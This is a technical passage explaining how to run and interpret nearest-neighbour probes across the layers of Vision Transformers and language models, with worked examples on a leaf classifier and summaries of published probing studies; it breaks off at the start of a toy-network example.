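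Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) set out the now-standard version of this probe for Vision Transformers in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. They used it to evaluate DINO, a method for training image networks without labels. They took their voting rule from Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), who had used it on convolutional networks in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*. Wu and colleagues reduced each picture to 128 numbers, so the whole ImageNet training set fitted into about 600 megabytes, and comparing one picture with all the others took 20 milliseconds. Both groups used only the final output when they ran nearest neighbours on their own networks. To draw a curve across depth, the experimenter applies the same method to every layer.

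### Where in the block to read

*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) lists eight places inside a Vision Transformer block where one can collect vectors. They are the outputs of the two normalisation steps, the attention sub-layer, the two additions to the residual stream, and the three steps of the feed-forward sub-layer (the first matrix, the activation function and the second matrix). Most researchers use the output of the second addition, which for layer 7 is x₇.

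Probing other places within a layer can give better scores. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports more than 144,000 tests of linear probes on vision and language models. Compared with probing the final layer's residual stream, choosing both the layer and the place within it improved scores by substantially more than choosing the layer alone. For vision models, a good fixed choice was the output of the activation function in the last layer, which on average achieved 42% of the improvement available from the best combination. For language models, the output of the second normalisation step at 60% of the network's depth achieved 86%. The best places for a k-NN probe could be different. In the leaf classifier, for example, the activation function outputs 3,072 numbers instead of 768, and all of them would affect the distances.

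The choice also changes what the score measures. A probe on x₇ covers the whole stream, while a probe on f₇(x₆) covers only what layer 7 adds, although layer 7 computes that from the earlier layers' additions. The botanist should read from the same place in every layer. Many Vision Transformers normalise the stream once more between the last block and the head. If the botanist reads layer 12 after this normalisation and the other layers without it, a jump in the score at layer 12 might come from the normalisation.

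### Which token to use

Layer 7 outputs 197 vectors for each photograph, and the probe needs one. The class token's vector is the usual choice because the head uses it to classify the picture. In early layers, though, attention has moved little information into it. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) compares classifiers on photographs of 200 bird species. At layer 3 of DINOv2, a successor to DINO, a linear probe on the class token got 6.87% right, while a classifier that gathered evidence from the patches got 33.62%. The second classifier was also more elaborate, so the choice of token may not explain the whole gap.

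The simplest way to use the patches is to average their vectors. Whether this works better than the class token depends on how the network was trained. Fuller, Lowe and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Swingers*, tried both with k-NN probes on the last layer of several Vision Transformers. These are some of their accuracies on ImageNet:

| Network | Class token | Average of patches |
|---|---|---|
| SimDINOv2, 100 epochs | 78.1% | 63.8% |
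| MAE, 1,600 epochs | 48.1% | 48.0% |
| MAE, 100 epochs | 10.4% | 24.5% |

A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by reconstructing hidden patches. It can do this from the visible patches, so the training objective does not directly require the class token to summarise the picture. Testing only the class token would badly underestimate the MAE trained for 100 epochs. Averaging the patches, however, can let the background swamp a small object. If a leaf covers 20 of the 196 patches, about nine-tenths of the average comes from the background.

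A third option is to join vectors end to end. For their linear probes, Caron and colleagues joined the class tokens from the last four layers of a small Vision Transformer, which raised accuracy from 76.1% to 77.0%. In a larger model, joining the last class token to the average patch vector raised accuracy from 78.0% to 78.2%. Joining several layers makes no sense for a curve across depth, because each score would no longer belong to one layer. Joining the class token and the patch average from the same layer is reasonable, but the botanist should first scale them to the same length, or the longer vector will largely determine which neighbours are closest.

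Most language models process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that use this vector at each layer. The probes in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) use the average of all the tokens' vectors instead. The average depends less on whether the text ends with a full stop or a name, but it includes vectors from early tokens, which contain no information about later words.

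### Putting the features on the same scale

A difference of 5 in one feature adds more to the distance than a difference of 2 in another, even if the first feature varies widely for reasons unrelated to species. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, both with a mean of zero. The first has a standard deviation of 1 and separates oak from beech. The second has a standard deviation of 50 and is irrelevant. A test photograph of an oak leaf has the vector (1, 40), and the botanist has stored one oak at (1, 10) and one beech at (−1, 45).

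The Euclidean (straight-line) distance from the test vector is 30 to the oak and 5.4 to the beech, so the probe wrongly picks the beech. The botanist then standardises each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The test vector becomes (1, 0.8), the oak (1, 0.2) and the beech (−1, 0.9). The oak is now 0.6 away and the beech 2.0, so the probe correctly picks the oak.

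Dividing each vector by its length is a separate operation. It makes every vector one unit long, so that only direction matters. The usual measure of closeness is then the cosine similarity,

s = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2s, so cosine similarity and Euclidean distance rank the neighbours identically. They can disagree only if the vectors have different lengths. In the oak and beech example, using cosine similarity without standardising doesn't help, because the test vector is about 4.3 degrees from the oak and 2.7 degrees from the beech.

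*A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 image networks with and without normalised features. Normalisation made no significant difference to some networks but greatly improved the scores of others, especially those trained to fill in hidden parts of images. It won't necessarily help, because standardising also magnifies features that barely vary and may contain only noise.

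The botanist should calculate the means and standard deviations from the stored training vectors, separately for each layer, and use the same values for the test vectors. This is necessary because some features of the residual stream grow more than others with depth. If every vector at layer 11 simply became three times as long, all the distances would triple and the nearest neighbours would stay the same.

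### Counting the votes

In an equal vote, each of the k neighbours counts once. In the weighted vote that Wu and colleagues used, a neighbour with similarity s has weight exp(s/τ), and each class gets the sum of its neighbours' weights. They set the temperature τ to 0.07. A lower temperature gives the closest neighbours more influence.

Suppose k = 3. The closest neighbour belongs to class A and the other two to class B:

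| Neighbour's class | Similarity | Equal vote | Weight, exp(s/0.07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 383,500 |
| B | 0.84 | 1 | 162,800 |
| B | 0.83 | 1 | 141,100 |

Class B wins the equal vote by two to one, but A wins the weighted vote with 383,500 to B's total of about 304,000. Only the ratios between weights affect the result. At this temperature, each 0.07 drop in similarity reduces a neighbour's weight by nearly two-thirds. At a temperature of 0.1, the two B neighbours would narrowly outweigh the A neighbour, and the prediction would change back to B.

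A fixed temperature can also have different effects in different layers. Suppose the neighbours' similarities range from 0.97 to 0.99 at layer 2 and from 0.5 to 0.9 at layer 11. At layer 2, the closest neighbour has only about 1.3 times the weight of the furthest, so all the neighbours' votes count almost equally. At layer 11, it has about 300 times the weight, so a few close neighbours decide the result.

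Choosing the number of neighbours, k, involves a similar trade-off. With k = 1, a single mislabelled or unusual photograph can cause an error. A larger k reduces the effect of any one photograph but includes photographs that are less similar to the test photograph. If the botanist had stored only 15 photographs of a rare species, at least 185 of the 200 nearest neighbours would belong to other species.

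Weighting helps with rare classes, but it may not help enough. *Unsupervised Feature Learning in Remote Sensing* (2019) warns that the most common classes will dominate the vote if k is too large, even at a low temperature, and uses k = 50. Suppose 20 neighbours from a rare species point in almost exactly the same direction as the test vector, and 180 from a common species are 30 degrees away. At a temperature of 0.07, each rare neighbour has about seven times the weight of a common one. The common species still wins, because its 180 neighbours together weigh as much as about 27 rare ones.

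The botanist's store has 500 photographs of each species, so this problem doesn't arise. With an unbalanced collection, one could store equal numbers from each class or divide each class's votes by its number of stored examples. It also helps to report the average of the per-class accuracies, because overall accuracy can hide a complete failure on a rare class. A larger store is more likely to contain a close match for any test photograph, so scores from stores of different sizes aren't comparable. If the full training set is too big to store, the experimenter should draw several random samples and check how much the scores vary.

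### The standard protocol and its variations

Caron and colleagues take the class token's vector from the frozen network, find the 20 nearest training pictures and weight their votes with a temperature of 0.07. They copied the temperature from Wu and colleagues without tuning it, and found that 20 neighbours worked best in most of their runs. Wu and colleagues had used 200 neighbours, as Matsoukas and colleagues later did for medical images.

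Four papers from 2026 follow the outline of this method but differ in the details. *Two Global Crops Suffice* uses 10 neighbours and cosine similarity. *CODI* (Dai, Xu and colleagues) keeps the original temperature and tests four values of k. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (De Plaen, Jha and colleagues) and *Less Is More* (Astruc, Gonthier and colleagues), which uses satellite images, give each neighbour's vote equal weight.

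| Source | Scaling of the vectors | Vote | Values of k | How the authors chose k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Length 1 | Weighted, τ = 0.07 | 200 | Fixed |
| Caron and colleagues | Length 1 | Weighted, τ = 0.07 | 20 | Best in most runs |
| *CODI* | Length 1 | Weighted, τ = 0.07 | 10, 20, 100, 200 | Best final score |
| De Plaen and colleagues | Cosine similarity | Equal | 10, 20 | Best final score |
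| Fuller and colleagues | Standardised, then length 1 | Weighted, τ tuned | 1 to 1,000 | Best final score |
| Astruc and colleagues | Unscaled or length 1 | Equal | 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 | Separate validation set |

These papers mostly use the probe to compare the final representations of different networks. A k of 20 and a temperature of 0.07 may suit the last layer of a network trained with DINO but work poorly for layer 2 of a leaf classifier.

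### Choosing the settings without the test set

In three rows of the table, the researchers chose k using the same pictures they used to calculate the published score. This makes the score somewhat too high, because the setting that scores best does so partly by luck. Fuller and colleagues began with 144 combinations of k and temperature, and tried more whenever the best one was at the edge of the range. They treated every network the same way, so their comparisons between networks are more reliable than the individual scores.

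The bias is probably small on ImageNet, where the score comes from 50,000 pictures and has a standard error of about 0.2 points at 70% accuracy. With the botanist's 1,000 test photographs, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so choosing the settings with the best test score can inflate the accuracy much more. Astruc and colleagues use a better approach. They choose k, the type of distance and the token on a validation set, then calculate accuracy on separate test images.

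The botanist's validation photographs must also be ones that the network didn't train on. Fine-tuning has already pushed the stored photographs of each species together, so classifying each one by its neighbours among the other 4,999 would give scores that are too high and might favour the wrong settings. That method does work for a pretrained network that has never trained on leaves, and it needs no extra data.

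To plot scores across depth, one can use the same settings at every layer or choose the best settings for each. Using the same settings makes changes between layers easier to see, but may lower some layers' scores. Choosing them separately comes closer to the best score each layer can give. For the leaf classifier, a reasonable plan is to standardise the features, scale the vectors to length 1, choose one k and one temperature on the validation set, and then redraw the curve with a much smaller and a much larger k. If the highest point moves to a different layer, the botanist shouldn't rely on its exact position.

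Picking the best layer also requires separate data, because luck inflates the highest of 12 scores in the same way. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* used only 270 texts. It chose the layer by cross-validation on 216 of them, repeatedly training on some and checking on the rest, and used the other 54 only once, to test the chosen layer.

### Nearest neighbours or a linear probe

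A linear probe learns one weight per feature for each class. For the leaf classifier, this means 7,680 weights and ten constants at each layer. Researchers usually train the probe by gradient descent, and its score can depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Caron and colleagues gave this sensitivity as their reason for adding the k-NN probe, which has nothing to train. *CODI* trained its linear probes at eight learning rates for ten epochs and kept the best.

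There are ways to avoid this tuning. De Plaen and colleagues standardise the features so that one learning rate works for all their networks. *Norm or Direction?* uses a linear probe from 2026 that needs no learning rate at all. If the rows of X are the stored vectors and Y contains +1 for the correct class and −1 for the others, the best weights are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY,

which a computer can calculate directly. The experimenter still has to choose λ, which keeps the weights small. So the lack of a learning rate is a real convenience of the k-NN probe, but a weak reason to prefer it to every kind of linear probe.

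More importantly, a linear probe can learn to ignore useless features, whereas the distances in a k-NN probe include every feature. For example, one of a layer's 768 features might average 2 for oak and −2 for beech, while the other 767 are pure noise and every feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each species. A linear probe that found the useful feature would classify about 98% of leaves correctly. For the k-NN probe, the squared distance between two leaves of the same species averages 1,536, and a difference in species adds only 16. These squared distances have a standard deviation of about 78, so the nearest leaf will often belong to the wrong species.

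Something like this may explain a result that Wu and colleagues reported for an older network, the split-brain autoencoder. Its third convolutional layer outputs about 10,000 features. A linear classifier on that layer reached 35.4% accuracy on ImageNet, while a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 8.9%.

The k-NN probe can also do better than a linear one. Suppose summer oak leaves have a value of −2 on some feature, autumn oak leaves have 2, and all beech leaves are near 0. No single threshold separates oak from beech, but each leaf's nearest neighbours are the same species. On CIFAR10, one of Wu and colleagues' networks scored 80.8% with nearest neighbours and 75.4% with a linear classifier. They trained it to place similar pictures close together, which favours a method based on distance.

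Nearest-neighbour (k-NN) and linear probes usually rank networks in much the same order. Marks and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.99 between the two probes' scores across 26 networks, after normalising the features. Astruc and colleagues also found that the results largely agreed. But one of the modified masked autoencoders that Fuller and colleagues trained for 800 epochs beat the ordinary kind by 4.2 points with k-NN and lost to it by 1.1 points with a linear probe. And when De Plaen and colleagues added rotated pictures to a network's training, its k-NN score fell from 69.5% to 68.9% while its linear score rose from 74.7% to 75.1%.

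Even if the two probes agree about which network is best, they may disagree about which layer is best. The layers of one network can differ in how much irrelevant variation they contain, and this affects the k-NN probe more than the linear probe. The vectors are already stored, so it is worth running both probes at every layer. If the linear probe does well at layer 5 and the k-NN probe does badly, that layer's vectors contain readable information about the species, but the vectors for photographs of the same species aren't yet close together.

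### The baselines a curve needs

The simplest baseline is the accuracy of always answering with the most common class. For ten equally common species this is 10%, the same as chance, but if 60% of the test photographs showed oak, it would be 60%.

The second baseline is the network's input. The botanist can run the k-NN probe on the pixels (150,528 numbers for a 224 by 224 colour photograph) or on the average of the patch vectors before the first block. The class token can't serve as a baseline because it starts out the same for every photograph. For text, the equivalent is the average of the token vectors before the first block. If the input baseline scores 60% and layer 3 scores 62%, the layers up to that point have made the labels only slightly easier to read.

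The third baseline is an untrained copy of the network, which researchers often leave out. Wu and colleagues tested a convolutional network with random weights on ImageNet, where guessing gets 0.1% right. Nearest neighbours on the network's output got 3.5% right, and linear classifiers on its layers got between 11.6% and 17.1%. Random layers preserve some of the differences between pictures, so a score above chance doesn't prove that a layer learned anything useful in training.

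Scores can rise from one layer to the next even without training. In the untrained network, the linear score rose from 11.6% at the first layer to 17.1% at the second, and was still 14.1% at the fifth. The botanist should therefore plot the untrained Vision Transformer's score at every layer, using the same photographs, token and scaling, and average the curve over several random draws of the weights. Because the leaf classifier has been trained twice, a curve for the pretrained network before fine-tuning is also useful. The gap between the untrained and pretrained curves measures the effect of training on general photographs, and the gap between the pretrained and fine-tuned curves measures the effect of training on leaves.

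## How to read the nearest-neighbour curve across depth

Plotting the k-NN scores of all 12 layers gives a curve across depth. A steep rise at layer 7 can mean that layer 7 improved the representation, and a fall near the end can mean that the last layers degraded it. But the curve can also rise or fall because of how distances behave, the experimenter's choice of labels, or the training data.

### What a rise measures

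The gain at a layer is the probe's accuracy there minus its accuracy one layer earlier. For the leaf classifier, accuracy rises from 66% at layer 6 to 70% at layer 7, so the gain at layer 7 is 4 points. Because no layer can add information about the leaf, a gain means that the layer rearranged the outputs so that more leaves have neighbours of their own species. If the probe reads only the class token, a gain can also mean that attention brought in information from the patches.

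A gain needs an error estimate, just as a drop after reset does. If 90 of the botanist's 1,000 test photographs change from wrong to right between layers 6 and 7 and 50 change from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 4 points, with a standard error of about √140 / 1,000, or 1.2 points. That gain is probably real, but a gain of 1 point with a similar standard error could easily be chance.

Alain and Bengio used linear probes on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The probe's error fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the sixteenth, and rose only once, by one percentage point. They found the steady improvement surprising because training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes separable.

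The highest point of a curve can be far from its steepest rise. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, probed 12-layer BERT models in seven languages with a small neural network. When the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, accuracy peaked at layer 6.1 on average, but the largest gain came at layer 2.1. When it had to identify parts of speech, the first three layers supplied about 76% of the total gain. Most of the improvement comes before the middle layers, so someone who looked only at the peaks would place BERT's work on grammar too deep in the network.

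Kunz and Kuhlmann found that the largest gains for words used in an unusual role, such as a noun used as a verb, came earlier than for words in their usual role, at layer 1.3 on average instead of 2.3. They had expected the unusual words to need deeper layers. The order of the tasks also varied between the seven models, so a claim about where a property emerges should cover only the models tested.

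A layer can make some words easier to classify and others harder, and the simple gain shows only the net effect. Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore also gave the probe both layers' vectors at once and calculated

Acc(xᵢ and xᵢ₋₁ together) − Acc(xᵢ₋₁).

In their experiments, probing the joined vectors of two layers gave nearly the same pattern as the simple gain. This method suits a trained probe better than a k-NN probe. Joining two vectors adds their squared distances, so if one layer is noisy, the pair can score worse than the better layer alone.

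Gains are most informative when neighbouring layers differ in design. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, studied language models that alternate two types of layer. Full-attention layers can draw on any earlier token, while efficient layers use only nearby tokens or compress the past into a fixed-size summary. They hid a fact in a long text and trained a linear probe on each layer to identify it. In the middle of the network, accuracy rose almost only at the full-attention layers and sometimes fell at the efficient ones. Consistent with this, restricting full attention to about 2,048 tokens made predictions on long texts much worse, while restricting the efficient layers had little effect.

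### Why k-NN can miss classes that a line separates

Suppose a layer outputs one useful feature, which is 1 for oak and −1 for beech, and 100 noise features with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two leaves of the same species averages 200, with a standard deviation of about 28. A difference in species adds only (1 − (−1))² = 4.

A vote can accumulate many small advantages, so an addition of 4 can matter even beside a spread of 28. If the botanist stores 500 leaves of each species, the single nearest neighbour belongs to the right species about 66% of the time, and a vote of 30 neighbours is right about 88% of the time. With more noise features, the advantage nearly disappears. The table gives approximate calculated accuracies for the neighbour methods and for a simple linear probe that uses the difference between the average oak vector and the average beech vector.

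| Noise features | Nearest neighbour alone | Vote of 30 | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 88% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 63% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 54% | 62% |

In every row, a boundary at zero on the useful feature separates the species perfectly. The linear probe still fails in the last row because 1,000 examples are too few to pick out one useful feature among 10,000 useless ones. A low score from either probe therefore doesn't prove that the layer's output lacks information about the species.

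Now suppose the next layer multiplies the useful feature by 10 and leaves the rest alone. A difference in species now adds 20² = 400 to the squared distance, and the vote of the 30 nearest neighbours becomes almost perfect in all three rows. The layer has added no information, since dividing the feature by 10 would undo the change. Yet in the first row, the k-NN probe gains about 12 points at this layer, while the linear probe gains almost nothing.

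The k-NN probe would miss this change too if the features were standardised, because standardising returns the useful feature to its old scale. But if the layer encoded the species in 100 features, each 1 for oak and −1 for beech, the difference would also add 400 to the squared distance, and standardising wouldn't remove it. A rise that remains after standardising shows that the layer did more than rescale individual features. If the rise disappears, the layer may only have made a feature larger, which could still affect the layers above it.

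*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports a similar gap between the two kinds of reading in transformers for tabular data, where the correct class could become predictable from a layer's output before the classes had separated geometrically.

### When a few features or examples dominate

In the deeper layers of language models, the vectors often crowd into a narrow cone. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) describes this pattern, called anisotropy, in its review of earlier work. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared part of length 10 and an individual part of length 1, with the individual parts at right angles to the shared part and to one another. Any two vectors then have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99. The shared part cancels out of Euclidean distances, but it pushes all the cosine similarities towards 1, so a vote weighted by cosine similarity gives the neighbours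 almost equal weight. Subtracting the average vector before measuring angles solves this.

If a feature that varies for reasons unrelated to species grows in scale at layer 10, the k-NN curve may drop there even though the species is as easy to separate as before. The botanist can redraw the curve with standardised features and see whether the drop remains.

These patterns are poor guides to the best layer when used alone. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) chose layers by their geometry, without using labels, and scored the choices with trained probes. On average over 383 combinations of text encoder, dataset and test settings, the least anisotropic layer scored 0.88 points below the last layer. An index that combined several geometric properties with a mild preference for late-middle layers scored 1.20 points above the last layer, and the best layer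 in each case scored 3.00 points above it.

Some stored examples can also appear among the nearest neighbours of far more test examples than others do. In the example with 100 noise features, each stored leaf is among the 30 nearest neighbours of 3% of test leaves on average. But some stored vectors are shorter, and shorter vectors tend to be closer to the test leaves. A stored leaf whose noise features have a squared length of 72, instead of the usual 100, is among the 30 nearest for about 18% of test leaves, compared with about 0.1% for a stored leaf with a squared length of 128.

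Researchers call such frequent neighbours hubs. One mislabelled hub can add a wrong vote to hundreds of predictions. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes this cause, though hubs can still form where many vectors point in similar directions. The botanist can check for hubs by counting how often each stored photograph appears among the neighbours at each layer. If the count for a few photographs jumps at the layer where accuracy falls, the botanist should check their labels first.

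### Prediction depth

A curve of average accuracy can't show whether the same images are hard at every layer. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured each image's prediction depth, which is the first layer where the k-NN probe agrees with the network's final answer and the probes at all later layers do too. They used 30 neighbours and found similar probe accuracies with 3 or 10.

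Here are invented results for four photographs, with O for oak, B for beech and M for maple:

| Photograph | Probe answers, layers 1 to 12 | Network's answer | True species | Prediction depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B B O O O O O O O O O O | Oak | Oak | 3 |
| 2 | O O O O B B B O O O O O | Oak | Oak | 8 |
| 3 | B M M M M M M M M M M M | Maple | Oak | 2 |
| 4 | O O O O O O O O O O B O | Oak | Oak | 12 |

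The probes classify photograph 2 as oak from the start, but its prediction depth is 8 because they switch to beech for three layers. Photograph 3 has the lowest depth although the network gets it wrong, because depth is measured against the network's answer, not the true species. Photograph 4 shows a weakness of the measure, since a single probe moved its depth from 1 to 12 and the vote at layer 11 may have been as close as 16 to 14. The botanist should check how many depths change when k changes.

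Baldock and colleagues tested two convolutional networks (ResNet18 and VGG16) and a fully connected network on four datasets of small pictures. For each combination of network and dataset, they trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of the data. The average depth was lowest for pictures of clothing, followed by house numbers, CIFAR10 and then CIFAR100, which has 100 classes. Mislabelled or confusing pictures had higher depths than clear, typical ones.

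A picture's depth was highly consistent between networks trained from different random seeds. It was also consistent between architectures, though more so between the two convolutional networks than between VGG16 and the fully connected network. Predictions for low-depth pictures usually stabilised earlier in training and were more often correct. For VGG16 on CIFAR10, depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the gap between the network's two highest class scores, so predictions for lower-depth pictures also tended to be more confident.

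Low depth goes with a stable answer, but that answer can be wrong. The researchers compared each picture's depth with and without that picture in the training set. Small garden birds had low depths in both cases. Birds flying against a blue sky had a low depth when they were new to the network, because it confidently classified them as aeroplanes, but a high depth when they were in the training set with the label "bird". Ostriches had a high depth when they were new, because they were ambiguous, but a low depth after the network had trained on them with their labels, because they were then easy to group with other birds.

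For the 100 pictures that came closest to the ostrich pattern, the full network was right only 25% of the time, while a k-NN probe at layer 4 was right 98% of the time. This is evidence that later layers can turn a correct early prediction into a wrong answer. The result can't be used directly to improve a classifier, because the researchers chose these pictures partly by how networks handled them after training on their correct labels, which aren't available for a new photograph.

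### How researchers have used prediction depth since

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, used prediction depth to find shortcuts, features that match the label in the training data but not in real use. They trained networks on stacked pairs of small pictures, where either half was enough to solve the task, then blanked out the top half. When the top picture was a handwritten digit (average depth 2.2) and the bottom one an item of clothing (3.9), a ResNet18 got 99.95% of intact test pairs right but only 50.75% without the digit, about the same as guessing. When the top picture came from CIFAR10 (6.8), the network got 98.95% right without it. Both times, the network had relied on the easier half. In all their experiments, a peak in the depths at early layers revealed the shortcut within two epochs, when validation accuracy showed no sign of it.

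*Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025) compared prediction depth with human judgement, using labels from about 50 people for each of 10,000 CIFAR10 pictures. For some pictures that people agreed on, the network settled on a prediction only in its late layers, often because of cluttered backgrounds or text. The network misclassified a truck without a cabin as a ship, with a very low prediction depth.

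For language models, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* replaces the k-NN probe with a learned map from each layer to the model's own output layer. In all 11 tasks reported for Pythia 12B, the resulting prediction depth correlated positively with how long the model took to learn each example, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. Applying the output layer directly, without the learned map, changed the correlation for one task from 0.59 to −0.34. Prediction depth therefore depends on the probe as well as the network, so depths from different probes aren't comparable.

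It is less clear whether harder inputs always take more layers. In *When Does Depth Help?*, most predictions of a 24-layer tabular model settled early, but more than a quarter didn't. Csordás and colleagues measured the use of depth in other ways. They found that models trained from scratch on maths problems used more layers when the problems needed more steps, but a Llama model they fine-tuned mostly didn't.

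Baldock and colleagues didn't test transformers. In a Vision Transformer, a k-NN probe on the class token may settle late only because attention hasn't yet gathered the evidence from the patches. The botanist should also calculate depths from the average patch vector, and treat a photograph as hard only if both depths are high.

### Why the curve can fall before the end

Wrong training labels are one reason the curve can fall in later layers. Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR10 training pictures random labels and trained VGG16 until it had memorised them. In the earlier layers, the k-NN probes tended to put a mislabelled picture in its true class. In the later layers, they increasingly gave it the false label from training. Accuracy against the true classes therefore rises and then falls for these pictures, even though the network has learned the labels it was trained on.

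Most of the other evidence about falls comes from trained probes. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models, including BERT, Pythia and Llama 3, on 32 tasks that used the layer's vectors to classify, cluster or rank texts. In nearly every task, some earlier layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised in the pretraining task, such as predicting the next token.

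Skean and colleagues also tested five kinds of image transformer on ImageNet. Scores rose up to the last layer in four of them and peaked in the middle only in AIM, which learns to predict image patches in order, as a language model predicts words. They concluded that this type of training causes the middle peak.

*Layer by layer, module by module* disputes that explanation. The image models' pretraining data included ImageNet, so the test couldn't show what happens on unfamiliar pictures. The researchers ran linear probes on an ordinary Vision Transformer, using 11 other sets of test pictures. The less the pictures resembled the pretraining data, the more probe accuracy fell over the last layers, so a fall doesn't require AIM's way of training. After the network was fine-tuned on each task, the curves rose all the way to the last layer. But the study used a single network and judged how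 unfamiliar each dataset was from the network's accuracy after fine-tuning, which also depends on how hard the task is.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* describes a better-controlled test on 15 image models. The researchers trained linear probes on clean CIFAR10 images and tested them on corrupted versions, such as blurred or noisy ones. As the corruption became more severe, the best depth to probe moved earlier. Across 18 datasets, probing at the best place also helped more where the standard probe made more errors (rank correlation 0.87). That correlation is weaker evidence than the corruption test, because a probe that already scores 99% has almost no room to improve.

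The two explanations are compatible. In both, the last layers adapt to the pretraining task, which lowers a probe's accuracy when its task needs different features. The k-NN curve of a leaf classifier fine-tuned on correctly labelled leaves should therefore rise all the way to the last layer. If the same network's curve peaks at layer 9 before fine-tuning, layer 9 may be a better source of features than the last layer for a project that can't fine-tune the network.

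The peak also depends on which labels the experimenter chooses. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) uses linear probes to predict whether each image patch contains an object's boundary. In a pretrained Vision Transformer, average precision, a score with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.46 before the first block to 0.83 at layers 5 and 6, then fell to 0.80 at layer 8. With random weights, it stayed near 0.60 from layer 3 to layer 8, so the late fall came from the trained weights. A layer that makes boundaries harder to detect may still make the species easier to identify.

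The peak can also move depending on how the experimenter turns a layer's output into one vector. Batra and colleagues tested 25 text models on 13 datasets. The best layer was in the first third of the network in 61% of cases when they averaged the token vectors, and in the last third in 67% of cases when they used the class token. Two studies of the same model could therefore find very different best layers even if neither made a mistake.

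### The place within the block matters as much as the depth

*Layer by layer, module by module* compares the residual stream at the end of each block with the other places inside it. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes at the best layer for each place:

| Test pictures | Residual stream | After the feed-forward activation function |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 92.1% | 85.3% |
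| CIFAR10 with motion blur | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR10 with speckle noise | 59.8% | 63.4% |
| Sketches | 33.0% | 34.9% |

Probing the activation function's output gave worse results on familiar kinds of picture and better results on unfamiliar ones. Probing the output of the second feed-forward matrix, which the sub-layer adds to the stream, usually gave the worst results. The difference may arise because the activation function's output has four times as many features, so it can represent different properties more separately.

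In the larger study, the best combination of layer and place included the activation function's output in 65% of 270 pairings of an image model with a dataset. Searching over depth alone, by choosing the best layer in the residual stream, achieved an average of only 32% of the possible improvement, compared with 42% from switching to the activation function's output at the last layer.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* shows the same thing more clearly in language models. Reading the residual stream at 60% of the network's depth instead of at the end changed average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points. Reading the output of the second normalisation step at that depth raised it by 2.0 to 3.5 points in all nine models. Normalising each token's vector before averaging may have kept a few very long vectors from dominating the average.

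The two image studies got different results for the activation function's output at the last layer. In the first, it became much worse when the pictures were unfamiliar, but in the second it was a good choice. This could be because the first study used the class token and the second averaged the patches, but neither tested this.

### Whether k-NN would show the same pattern

All of these comparisons between places in the block use linear probes. They are the results least likely to carry over to k-NN, because a k-NN probe can't filter out the useless features among the 3,072 in the activation function's output.

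The falls near the end are more likely to carry over to k-NN, because some of the results of Skean and colleagues come from clustering and ranking texts, which also depend on distances between vectors. For image models, a k-NN curve could fall even further than a linear one. If pretraining treated all leaves as one class, the last layers may pull oak and beech leaves together. This is the earlier example in reverse. Dividing the useful feature by 10 would cut the k-NN score from nearly perfect to 88%, while the linear probe would stay above 99%. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) reports that middle layers tended to beat the last one in both VGG-19 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR10, but that the size of the advantage depended on the probe.

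The two probes differ most on the network's own training pictures. In VGG16, Baldock and colleagues found that a linear probe could separate all the CIFAR10 training pictures after the first convolution, whereas the k-NN probe's accuracy stayed lower until the network had grouped the pictures in each class together. With linear probes, nearly every training picture would have had a very low prediction depth, so the measure couldn't have distinguished garden birds from ostriches. A linear probe's curve on training pictures is therefore nearly useless for comparing layers.

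## Whether the layers that can be read are the layers a model needs

A probe can do well at a layer whose trained weights the network barely needs, and fail at a layer the network can't work without. A three-layer toy network can produce both results.

### Both disagreements in one small network

Suppose two plant species differ only in which leaf edges occur with which stalk lengths. Leaves of species A are either lobed with a long stalk or smooth-edged with a short one, and species B has the other two combinations. Let e be 1 for a lobed edge and −1 for a smooth one, and let s be 1 for a long stalk and −1 for a short one. Then e × s is 1 for species A and −1 for species B. If all four combinations are equally common, neither feature alone helps identify the species.

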